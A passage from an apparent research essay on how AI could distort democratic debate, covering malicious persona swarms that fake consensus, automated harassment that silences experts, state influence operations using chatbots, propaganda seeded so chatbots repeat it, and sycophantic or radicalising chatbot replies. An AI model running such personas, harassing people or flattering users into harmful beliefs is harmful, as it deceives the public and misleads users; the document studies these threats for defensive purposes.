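*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that somebody could supply those false members. Baronchelli, who worked on the naming experiment, is one of its 22 authors. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Its main concern is synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree.

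The mechanism works without a persuasive argument. Suppose a reader finds 20 genuine comments on a proposal to suspend an AI system, 12 in favour and 8 against. If an operator uses ten false personas to add one comment each against the proposal, the reader sees 18 of 30 comments opposing suspension, and a 40% minority looks like a 60% majority. Making that minority look like half of the discussion takes only one false comment for every five genuine ones.

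Parts of this are documented and parts are projections, although Schroeder and colleagues often describe both in the same confident tone:

- **Persistent identities.** Developers have already combined language models with memory, planning and communication between agents. That one adversary could run thousands of lasting personas is a projection from these components.
- **Varied wording.** Studies cited in the article found that people rate falsehoods written by models as more human-like than those written by humans. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so varied text and posting times should make a swarm harder to catch. How much harder is unknown.
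- **Adaptation.** The article suggests that swarms may run millions of small tests and spread whichever messages do best. This is a forecast. Clicks and replies are also a poor guide to whether anyone's view of the norm has changed.
- **Long presence.** Software can obviously post around the clock. The claim that agents embedded in a community for years would gradually change its language and identity is the most speculative of the four.

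Results differ on how much a long presence would help. In the spiral-of-silence simulation, even a slight imbalance silences people if it lasts long enough. In the naming experiment, minorities below the threshold persisted until the end but still lost the people they had converted.

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts, but they are less careful when they write that citizens update their opinions according to peer norms more than evidence. The experiments on norms support the narrower claim that apparent agreement changes what people believe about others and what they do in public. Private opinions changed in Tankard and Paluck's first experiment and over time among Princeton's male students, but they did not change after either Supreme Court decision, and anonymous donations in Pittsburgh did not change.

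A swarm would combine targeted persuasion with diffuse influence. Each message could fit the beliefs and slang of a particular community, and together the messages could change people's sense of what most others think. Weak results for tailored messages are only limited reassurance, because tailoring in a swarm mainly has to make a persona pass as a member of the group, which is easier than winning an argument.

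The signals in all of these experiments came from people or institutions, so none measures how readers respond to AI personas. To test this directly, researchers would place participants in a realistic discussion, vary the share of AI personas, and then ask participants separately what they think, what they believe others think and what they would be willing to post. Researchers should also tell some participants that a single operator runs all the personas.

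### Reasons to expect smaller effects

That last condition matters because people have good reason to discount sources they know to be linked. If the reader of the 30 comments learned that ten came from one operator and counted them as a single voice, apparent opposition would fall from 60% to 43%, close to the true figure. A swarm therefore depends on hiding that its accounts share an operator. Participants in the AI conversation experiments often knew they were talking to a machine meant to persuade them and still changed their answers, so a persuasive chatbot does not depend on concealment in the same way.

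Readers can rarely tell which accounts are linked. If they know only that some accounts are fake, they may discount all of them, including the genuine majority. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators might welcome exposure for this reason, and that people could dismiss real users as bots. Opinion polls offer an independent check, but they seem to do little to correct perceived norms. Most Americans supported legal access to abortion before the 2022 leak, but many people realised this only after the protests.

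Attempts to correct a misperceived norm also suggest that the effects on behaviour may be modest. Schroeder and Prentice had first-year students at Princeton spend 20 minutes discussing either pluralistic ignorance about drinking or how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported 3.1 drinks a week and the others 5.1. The difference was only about a third of a standard deviation and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). The researchers followed up 143 of the 452 students. They also treated the students as independent in the analysis, although the discussions took place in groups, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

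The discussion may not have worked by correcting the misperception, because by the follow-up the gap between students' own comfort with drinking and their estimate of the average student's comfort had narrowed equally in both groups. Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion instead weakened the pressure to conform, because students had learned that support for heavy drinking was not universal. If they are right, a swarm might change behaviour by adding a few voices to a side that had seemed to have none, even if it could not fake a majority.

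A single discussion is also brief compared with months of watching other students drink. A swarm that stayed in a community would be more like those months of exposure, so the modest effects of brief corrections do not show that a sustained false norm would have equally weak effects.

A stronger limit is that perceived norms influence people less in private. People in Pittsburgh behaved the same in private whichever candidate they thought was popular, and voters mark their ballots alone. Synthetic consensus should therefore affect posts, protests and open legislative votes more than secret ballots. A minister's decision is public, and ministers try to anticipate how voters will react. Someone who wanted to keep an AI system running after an accident might find it easier to convince the minister that the public opposes a suspension than that the system is safe.

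## Studies of online hate and harassment

Abuse can discourage people from expressing a view by making it unpleasant or frightening to do so. This is more direct than the effect of a false majority, which discourages them by making their view look unpopular. Studies of online hate measure three separate outcomes: what bystanders think of the people under attack, what bystanders consider acceptable to say, and whether the people under attack keep taking part. If those people leave, public debate can change without anyone changing their opinion.

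### One person, many weak acts and a crowd

Hate speech disparages people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* distinguishes it from harassment, in which abusers repeatedly and systematically single out individuals. The two overlap when, for example, abusers attack a journalist both for an article and for being Muslim.

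Harassment has features of both targeted persuasion and diffuse influence. It is targeted because harassers choose a person and often want that person to stop doing something. But the pressure can come from hundreds of people who each send one message, so it adds up as diffuse influence does. If the abuse is public, many other people also read it, and each gets a weak exposure that nobody designed for them.

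Suppose 300 people each post one insult under a scientist's article, and 50,000 others see some of the insults. An experiment on reading a single insult might show no effect, and a poll of the 50,000 might show no change in their opinions. Both results could be correct even if the 300 insults together had led the scientist to stop giving interviews.

### Whether bystanders become more prejudiced

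One theory is that repeated exposure to hate speech desensitises bystanders. The first insult to a minority may shock a reader, but after hundreds the shock wears off, the insults seem less harmful and the reader feels less sympathy for the victims. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) tested this with two nationwide surveys in Poland, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment on 76. In the first survey, as described in Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*, adults reported how often they encountered hate speech about Muslims or about gays and lesbians, then rated how offensive they found six derogatory statements. More frequent exposure was associated with lower sensitivity to such statements, which was in turn associated with greater prejudice.

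A survey like this can't show which came first. Someone who already dislikes Muslims may spend time on sites where hate speech is common and may also find it less offensive, so prejudice could explain both the exposure and the low sensitivity. The experiment should have been more informative, but its result is in doubt. Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025) recalculated the effects for a systematic review, *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*. By their calculation, exposure in the experiment reduced people's intention to discriminate by 0.47 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with the original paper's title. The two papers may use different outcomes, or someone may have reversed a scale.

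In Hsueh, Yogeeswaran and Malinen's *Rush to judgment*, participants read an online article followed by comments supposedly from other readers. Those who saw prejudiced comments wrote more prejudiced comments than those who saw comments opposing prejudice. They also showed more prejudice toward the targeted group on measures of both conscious and unconscious attitudes. The sample was small (137 adults, according to Science for Writers' *Biased Online Comments Influence Our Own Prejudicial Attitudes and Behaviors*, 2015). Because the study compared two opposite sets of comments, it also can't show whether the prejudiced comments increased prejudice or the opposing ones reduced it.

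Madriaza and colleagues combined results from 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. Their estimates from experiments, in standard deviations, include:

| Outcome after exposure to hate | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes toward the group | 8 | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.82 |
| Negative stereotypes of the group | 9 | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 |
| Trust between groups | 2 | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 |
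| Support for political violence | 2 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
| Aversion to the hateful content | 2 | 0.03 | −1.22 to 1.28 |

If the standard deviation is 25 points, the effect on negative attitudes is about 10 points, similar to the average effect of the AI conversations in the UK. But the interval runs from almost zero to 21 points, and the results of individual studies varied even more. Madriaza and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study would probably lie between −1.05 and 1.88 standard deviations, so the next experiment could easily find that exposure to hate makes people much more prejudiced, or much less. Desensitisation should lower aversion, but the estimate for aversion is too imprecise to support or contradict that theory.

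The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. Only eight of the 22 randomised experiments clearly described a sound method of randomisation, and 13 gave too little information to tell whether the groups were alike at the start. Some individual figures are also hard to believe. The review lists one study in which exposure lowered support for freedom of expression by 5.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a fall of 138 points on a 100-point scale, so a mistake in the data or the conversion is more likely than a real effect. Only two of the studies followed people over time, so the review provides almost no evidence on whether the effects fade or accumulate.

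A field experiment in India tested a longer change in exposure. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a video platform similar to TikTok to replace the personalised feeds of two million users with randomly chosen posts, while another six million kept the usual algorithm. The random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw by 27% over a month. Kalra counted political posts as toxic if they attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and Kalra could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points.

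This null result is less informative than the size of the experiment suggests. The average user with the ordinary algorithm saw 19 toxic posts in a month, so a 27% reduction meant about five fewer. Even among the users who had previously seen the most, the reduction was about 19 posts. Seeing a few more or fewer hateful posts evidently doesn't transform people's politics, but the experiment can't show what years of heavy exposure would do.

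### What people are willing to write

There is better evidence that hostile surroundings make people write more hostile things. In *Normative change and culture of hate* (2018), Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter built an online forum and paid 180 people in Germany to comment on nine pictures about feminism, refugees, poverty and the rights of sexual minorities. Under each picture, participants saw comments the researchers had selected from an earlier session. Raters then scored each participant's comments from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile), without knowing which comments that participant had seen.

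| Comments already visible | New comments scoring 7 or more | Change in average hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, neutral and hostile | 5.9% | – |
| Friendly and neutral | 1.0% | −0.39 |
| Friendly only | 4.1% | −0.40 |
| All three kinds, with replies criticising the hostile ones | 4.4% | −0.14 |

Removing the hostile comments was the only change that significantly reduced the share of new comments that were hostile. Objecting to them had no significant effect on either measure, possibly because the original insults stayed visible and still showed readers that people in this forum write such things. Participants also had no reason to expect replies to their own comments, so the criticism may have deterred them less than it would in a real discussion.

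The main result depends on few people. Among the 47 participants who saw all three kinds of comment, 11 wrote all 24 of the group's hostile comments. After the researchers had removed the hostile examples, three of 46 participants wrote hostile comments. In the friendly-only forum, average hostility fell but extreme comments remained fairly common. This odd result may be due to chance, because one participant wrote seven of the 15 extreme comments.

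The visible comments seem more likely to have shown participants what they could get away with than to have changed many people's views of refugees after ten minutes in a forum. In another study, Álvarez-Benjumea found that the effect of offensive speech came mainly from people already more likely to hold anti-immigrant views. They kept quiet when nobody else was being offensive and spoke up when others were. Donors in Pittsburgh behaved similarly when they learned that Trump had won the area.

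People can learn what a forum tolerates without changing their beliefs about what the wider public thinks. *Hate Speech as an Indicator for the State of the Society* reports an experiment in which participants saw no, few or many hateful comments about either Muslims or homosexuals. The number of hateful comments did not affect what participants thought the public believed about either group. Its effect on support for discriminatory demands depended on participants' existing attitudes, which could mean that the same comments polarize a society without changing its average attitude.

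Longer exposure might also change the wider norm. In *Media of Contempt*, Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020) surveyed 1,060 Polish adults about their news sources, and 628 of them again six months later. Frequent users of social media considered anti-Muslim hate speech more normal than people who got their news from traditional media did, and were more prejudiced against Muslims. As in the earlier Polish surveys, the prejudice may have come first.

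Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested how hostility spreads on real platforms. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension and recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them, chosen at random. It hid any text that an algorithm predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. This removed about 7% of what the platforms tried to show in the browser and lowered the average toxicity of the rest by 73% compared with the control group.

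Users' own posts and comments became less toxic too, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Toxicity did not change significantly on YouTube, where people mostly watch videos. Researchers call this contagion, but it can happen without any change in norms. People can't reply angrily to insults they don't see, and having fewer quarrels would make their writing less toxic even if their standards stayed the same. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants to rate how toxic seven posts were and found no significant difference between the groups. Only about half of the participants answered, so a modest change in standards could have gone undetected.

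In India, people's sharing responded less to what they saw. Kalra's users shared 20% fewer toxic posts when the feed was random, but much of that decline came from people who liked such posts spending less time on the app. When users with the random feed saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than users with the ordinary feed. Using a model of user behaviour, Kalra estimated that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. Dividing the fall in toxicity written by the fall in toxicity seen gives a corresponding figure of roughly 0.3% to 0.4% for the browser experiment. The difference may arise because writing an insult during a quarrel depends more on the surroundings than deciding to share a video does.

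Platforms have a commercial reason to leave hostile posts up. When the extension in the browser experiment hid toxic content, participants spent 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube, with no significant change on Twitter. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and spent about two more minutes a day on other social media sites, where the extension hid nothing. The random feed in India reduced time on the app by 35%, but it also removed everything else the algorithm had chosen for each user.

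### Whether the people under attack keep taking part

The studies so far are mainly about people who read online hate. Madriaza and colleagues excluded research on direct victims, so their review can't show whether abuse silences the people it targets.

Wikipedia has an unusually complete record of what people do after an attack because it keeps every edit and comment, including comments later deleted. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) examined 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. They counted the days on which an editor made at least one edit in the 100 days before and after a toxic comment, and compared the change with that of similarly active editors who had received a non-toxic comment.

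Wikipedia editors lost between 0.3 and 1.9 active days after a toxic comment, depending on the language, and 1.2 days in English. The loss is small for any one person, but Smirnov and colleagues calculate that it adds up to 265 years of activity on the English edition. An active day may contain only a single correction, so the total is not 265 years of full-time work.

Editors also varied widely around the average, from those who carried on as usual to those who never came back. Newcomers seem to be the most vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue. Even without a toxic comment, 47% of new editors on the English edition left after a single contribution, compared with 0.7% of those who had just made their hundredth.

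These are correlations, and the control group doesn't rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that a wider conflict could cause both the insult and the loss of activity. An editor whose work others keep deleting may be insulted during the dispute but leave because of the deletions. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors as evidence that toxicity can drive people away by itself. Among those who had witnessed harassment, 20% said they had stopped contributing for a while and 5% said they had stopped altogether.

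Self-reports have different weaknesses. People who had left Wikipedia for good were less likely to see the survey, which would make the 5% too low. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, which would make it too high. The same problems affect any survey that asks journalists, politicians or scientists whether abuse has made them withdraw. A politician who retired partly because of poor polling may blame only the abuse. A journalist who has gradually begun to avoid a subject may not notice, or may not want to admit it. Surveys also can't show what the same people would have done without the abuse.

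Reducing hostility in general does not seem to make ordinary users speak more. In the browser experiment, hiding toxic content had no significant effect on how often people posted or reacted on Twitter in the browser. It reduced their Twitter posts from phones, where the extension hid nothing, by about 31% relative to the average. But few participants had probably been targets of sustained abuse, so the result is weak evidence of how a politician who receives threats every day would respond.

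Removing hostile posts may make some people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people in a similar experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks without toxic posts, participants' symptoms of anxiety and depression had increased by 0.15 standard deviations and their loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. The increase in symptoms was larger among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and most of the toxic political posts that clearly took a side were on the user's side. The researchers suggest that filtering these posts cut people off from their peers' arguments. If so, some people may stay in a hostile discussion because their friends are in it, and a filter that protects targets of abuse could also isolate them.

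### How silencing accumulates

Withdrawal can accumulate even when attitude change doesn't, as is often the case. In the decay model, a small change in attitude fades unless another message reinforces it, but someone who has closed an account doesn't automatically return. If each abusive message had a 1% chance of making its target leave for good, only 37% of targets would remain after 100 messages each. This could happen without any lasting effect on those who stayed, and an experiment with one message would need thousands of participants to detect the 1%.

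The assumption of a constant risk could be wrong in either direction. People who have endured 50 attacks may have learned to ignore them or be close to giving up. The Wikipedia figures fit the idea that those who remain are harder to drive out, but they don't show that abuse toughens anyone, because experienced editors are the people who were committed enough to stay in the first place.

Removing speakers from a debate can change it with less effort than persuading the audience. If 100 experts speak publicly about whether to suspend an AI system, with 50 on each side, and abuse drives out 20 of those who favour suspension, the public hears 50 experts against and 30 in favour. An even split then looks like a 62.5% majority against suspension. To create the same impression by adding fake experts, an operator would need about 33 of them, and fake experts are much harder to pass off than fake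 members of the public.

Measured in person-points, this campaign has achieved nothing, because no expert or listener has changed their opinion. Listeners may change their minds later because they hear fewer arguments for one side or because that side seems to be losing. Researchers who measured only this later change would attribute it to the experts still speaking and miss the abuse that silenced the others.

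Harassment that silences people has the most effect when few others can do what the silenced people do. After an accident, for example, perhaps a dozen engineers understand the system well enough to explain what went wrong. If half of them stop talking to the press, a minister loses information that the millions of other people who can comment on the accident cannot supply. In this respect harassment, even by thousands of strangers, is more like the targeted persuasion of officials than like a slant in a popular AI assistant.

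### Automating the abuse

In their article on AI swarms, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about synthetic harassment, in which software takes the place of a crowd of people. Evidence from abuse by humans suggests that this would do more to deter people from speaking than to persuade bystanders. Harassers currently need many willing people or a lot of time to keep up pressure on one target, but the operator of a swarm would need neither.

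Newcomers would be especially exposed to automated harassment, because they are numerous and individually obscure, so human harassers have little reason to pursue all of them. Smirnov and colleagues simulated an attack in which every new Wikipedia editor received a toxic comment after their first and second contributions, and the number of active editors fell considerably. Software could easily post two comments per newcomer. However, they assumed that toxic comments cause all of the additional departures seen in the real data, so the simulation probably overstates the damage.

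Targets usually can't tell when one operator is behind 300 insults, though they might discount the insults if they knew. A threat that includes a home address is frightening whether a person or a machine wrote it. Bystanders usually can't tell either, and in the German forum, merely seeing hostile comments seemed to make people more willing to post their own. A few hundred machine-written insults could therefore draw in human abusers, who would continue after the operator had stopped.

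It would be unethical to subject people to months of abuse, so researchers could instead study journalists, scientists or local politicians who already receive a great deal of it. They could offer a random half of them filtering, or an assistant who reads their messages first, then compare how often the two groups publish, on which subjects, and whether they are still in the job a year later. Counting publications would avoid relying on people's own explanations of why they fell silent. Researchers would also need to check what the filter removed, because hiding ordinary criticism as well could affect the results.

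## Observed influence operations and everyday AI use

Experiments show what influence can do under conditions that researchers choose, while records of real operations show what propagandists have achieved. These records are easy to misread because people use "impact" to mean output, reach or effect. Output is what an operation publishes, reach is how many real people see it, and effect is how it changes what those people think or do. AI has made output very easy to produce, but reach is harder to get, and hardly anyone measures effect.

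### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

The best measurement of an influence operation's effect predates the wide use of chatbots. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. The researchers estimate that about 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feed.

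That reach was very uneven. One percent of respondents received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. Based on the study's totals, about 15 people had well over a hundred Russian posts a day in their feeds for most of the year, while everyone else averaged less than one. The overall average in the last month was about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who already supported Donald Trump.

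Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, even the upper limit would have raised Trump's margin by only about 0.3 points, and only if every additional vote came from Clinton. That could have decided Michigan, which Trump won by about 0.23 points, but not Pennsylvania (0.72) or Wisconsin (0.77), and Clinton needed all three to win the election.

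The result for attitudes is less precise. For all but one of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is 5 points if the standard deviation is 25. In the decay model, the slanted assistant kept people's attitudes about 3.3 points from where they would otherwise have been, a shift this study could have missed. Exposure was also not randomly assigned, and the estimates depend heavily on a few people who had little room to move further toward Trump.

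The study is therefore good evidence that this campaign's posts failed to reach people who might have changed their minds, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a similar amount of slanted material reached everyone evenly, as it could through a popular assistant.

### What a null result on Twitter leaves open

Eady and colleagues limit their conclusion to Twitter posts. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. Russia also allegedly hacked its opponents to release damaging information at useful moments, and voters could have learned of the leaks through the news. An operation can also have an effect by being discovered. Years of argument about Russian interference probably reached many Americans who never had a Russian post in their feeds. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust,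 which questions about tariffs or a border wall would not measure.

Some operations try to distract people rather than change their opinions. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed in 2017 that Chinese state commenters distracted readers more than they argued with them. If cheerful posts about something else displace discussion of a local scandal, the operation has succeeded, even if no reader's opinion changes. A survey of attitudes would then show no effect. A better measure would be how much people discuss the topic, as in King's experiment with small news outlets.

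Distraction should be easy for language models, because the comments only need to be plausible and numerous. After an accident involving an AI system, a company or government that wanted to avoid a suspension could try to fill the discussion with other subjects instead of defending the system.

### Operations that use AI

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for running influence operations. The companies can read the operators' prompts, so they often know more than other observers about what an operation produced and what it was for. They know much less about the audience, and usually estimate reach from views, followers and replies.

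OpenAI rates operations in six categories according to how far they spread. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, few of those it has tracked rise above the first two. Its reports from the second half of 2026 include exceptions. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a June report, two campaigns from China got the lowest rating. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, describes a fake research institute that did somewhat better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers the two highest-rated operations:

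| Operation | Output | Signs of reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns | Comments and cartoons about data centres, electricity prices and US tariffs | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Russian "institute" | Posts promoting copied research and an index that flattered Russia | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
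| Russian-run think tank in Latin America | Research, fake leaked documents and fake recordings | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The two most successful operations relied on other people's credibility to gain reach. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the think tank recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and who produced much of its published research themselves. The Iranian operators pitched articles to editors under seven invented names. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

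*Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) argues that the main danger may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the persuasiveness of any one message. These cases support the point about coordination better than the one about scale. The Chinese operators could generate as many comments as they liked and still found almost no audience. OpenAI came to a similar view in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). One case involved Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, OpenAI noted that accounts' reach and coordination are important to a campaign's impact.

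Even the highest rating in the table is evidence of reach, not of effect. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, so officials must have worried that people would believe the story. Nobody knows how many did, or whether anyone joined the protests because of it. A rumour like this needs to be believed for only a day or two, so it would hardly matter if its effect faded, as the effects of most persuasion do.

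The reports are also a biased sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, so they may make misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. But the opposite bias may be worse, because a company can't report operations it fails to notice or those that run freely available models on the operators' own computers, and the operations that escape notice could be the most effective.

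OpenAI also has a stake in one of these debates, because the Chinese campaigns criticised the data centres that AI companies need. Accounts linked to one of the campaigns also falsely claimed that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. But the posts about electricity prices linked to genuine news stories and drew on worries that many Americans share. Exposing the operators shows that these accounts were fake, but not whether data centres raise household bills.

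### Propaganda written for machines

Schroeder and colleagues note that the Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few human visitors. The network seems not to be designed for human readers. Visitor counts could understate its reach, because if a chatbot absorbs its claims, they could spread to everyone who asks the chatbot about the subject.

For that to happen, the text must get into a model's training data or the pages it searches, the model must repeat the claim, and users must believe it. DFRLab's search of a public web archive supports the first step, but its tests of a Meta model left the second in doubt. Chatbots that search the web can repeat a claim within hours because they don't have to be retrained first.

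On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

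Other tests gave more reassuring results. In a study run between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against common election falsehoods, such as stories about rigged voting machines (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including some they had made themselves.

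The two sets of results are consistent if chatbots mainly repeat falsehoods that nobody has yet rebutted. The web has plenty of material debunking old stories about voting machines, but there was almost nothing reliable about the Talarico video on its first morning. Researchers call such a gap a data void. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or simply benefited when they repeated the story.

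If data voids are the main explanation, the number of articles the Pravda network publishes may matter less than whether anyone else has written about the same subject. An accident involving an AI system would create such a void. In the first hours, before investigators had published anything, a minister's staff who asked a chatbot what had happened might get the account of whoever posted first.

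### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI-generated advertising before the November 2026 midterm elections than in the 2024 election cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. By October the project had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considers the new figure almost certainly too low, since AI is hard to detect. These figures show that campaigns have changed how they make advertisements, but not that the new ones persuade people any better than the filmed ones they replaced.

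Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) covers a campaign against congressional candidates that two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees attributed to Russia. The Talarico video had more than 850,000 viewers in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. Many of those viewers must have lived outside Texas. If one in ten could vote there, and the video changed votes at the rate estimated for the average political advertisement in 2016, about 0.7 percentage points, it would have moved about 600 votes. The true number might be several times higher, because an accusation of misconduct could do more damage than an advertisement, or close to zero if most viewers had already made up their minds.

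*After the Vote*, a review by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful online content, found that the election results raised tensions within political communities but did not set off disruptive activity. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met just before the election had not settled how effective AI is in campaigns.

For diffuse influence, the most important figures are on how ordinary voters use AI. Xinhua cites a survey by a foundation for American political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. This use is spread far more evenly than exposure to the Russian posts on Twitter was. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information, but low trust may not protect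 people much, since most users of slanted writing assistants in the experiments did not suspect a slant.

Political groups are paying attention to what chatbots say about candidates. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on which sources the models cite. In a Senate race, the two sides' efforts may largely cancel out. In a race for county office, where there is little online about the candidates, one well-written website might supply most of what a chatbot says about both of them.

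### Ordinary conversations

People also have many conversations with AI that no campaign has tried to influence. Companies log these conversations and can use the logs to study what people ask, how often the model agrees with them, and whether its behaviour changes after an update. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) cites an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot was ten times more likely to respond affirmatively than critically to what users proposed. Some of that agreement is harmless, because much of what people tell a chatbot is true or sensible. To judge whether it agrees too readily, researchers would need to know how often it agreed with false statements.

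Researchers also can't tell from logs what would have happened without the chatbot. If someone's messages about immigration become angrier over six months, the chatbot may have encouraged this, or the person may have lost a job, changed their friends or read angrier news, and then brought the anger to the chatbot. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve the problem, just as it didn't for television, because people who talk to a chatbot for hours may be lonelier or more troubled to begin with. Studies such as Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment patterns in real conversations can find and count worrying exchanges, but they have no comparison group from which to estimate an effect on beliefs.

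Product updates could create a natural experiment. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because of concern that its agreeableness was validating negative emotions and reinforcing harmful beliefs. If a company released such a version to some users weeks before others, for reasons unrelated to who they were, researchers could compare the two groups, as earlier research compared towns with and without Fox News. Researchers could also survey the same people repeatedly, as in the Twitter study, and link their answers to their AI conversations if they consented. Surveys would measure beliefs better than logs alone, though people would still have chosen their own exposure to the AI.

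Diffuse influence may also appear in language, since AI models use certain words and phrases unusually often, and these can spread into what people write and say. A rise in such words in writing may only mean that people are pasting in text from a chatbot. A rise in unscripted speech is better evidence that people's own language has changed, although they may have picked up the words from colleagues who use AI rather than from AI directly. People also adopt fashionable words easily and rarely have a reason to resist them. They can do so without changing their views on an issue like the death penalty, so a change in vocabulary shows that exposure to AI is widespread but not that it shifts political attitudes.

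### Radicalisation without a recruiter

A few people talk with a chatbot so much, and about such dark subjects, that its influence on them is no longer diffuse. It is not targeted persuasion either, because nobody is trying to move them toward anything. The conversations are private, and the system may simply have learned that agreement keeps people talking.

Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten chatbots with scripted prompts on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The prompts imitated someone meeting extremist ideas for the first time, someone who already held them, and someone moving toward harmful action. The researchers rated the risk in about 1,800 responses. Of the 180 responses from Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, 162 were high-risk. Among mainstream systems, about one response in 30 was high-risk,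 and companion apps did worse than general-purpose assistants.

Two findings matter especially for long exposure. The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. The high-risk answers more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than called for violence, so a filter that detects only incitement would miss many of them. The outcome also depends on design, since Claude was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation.

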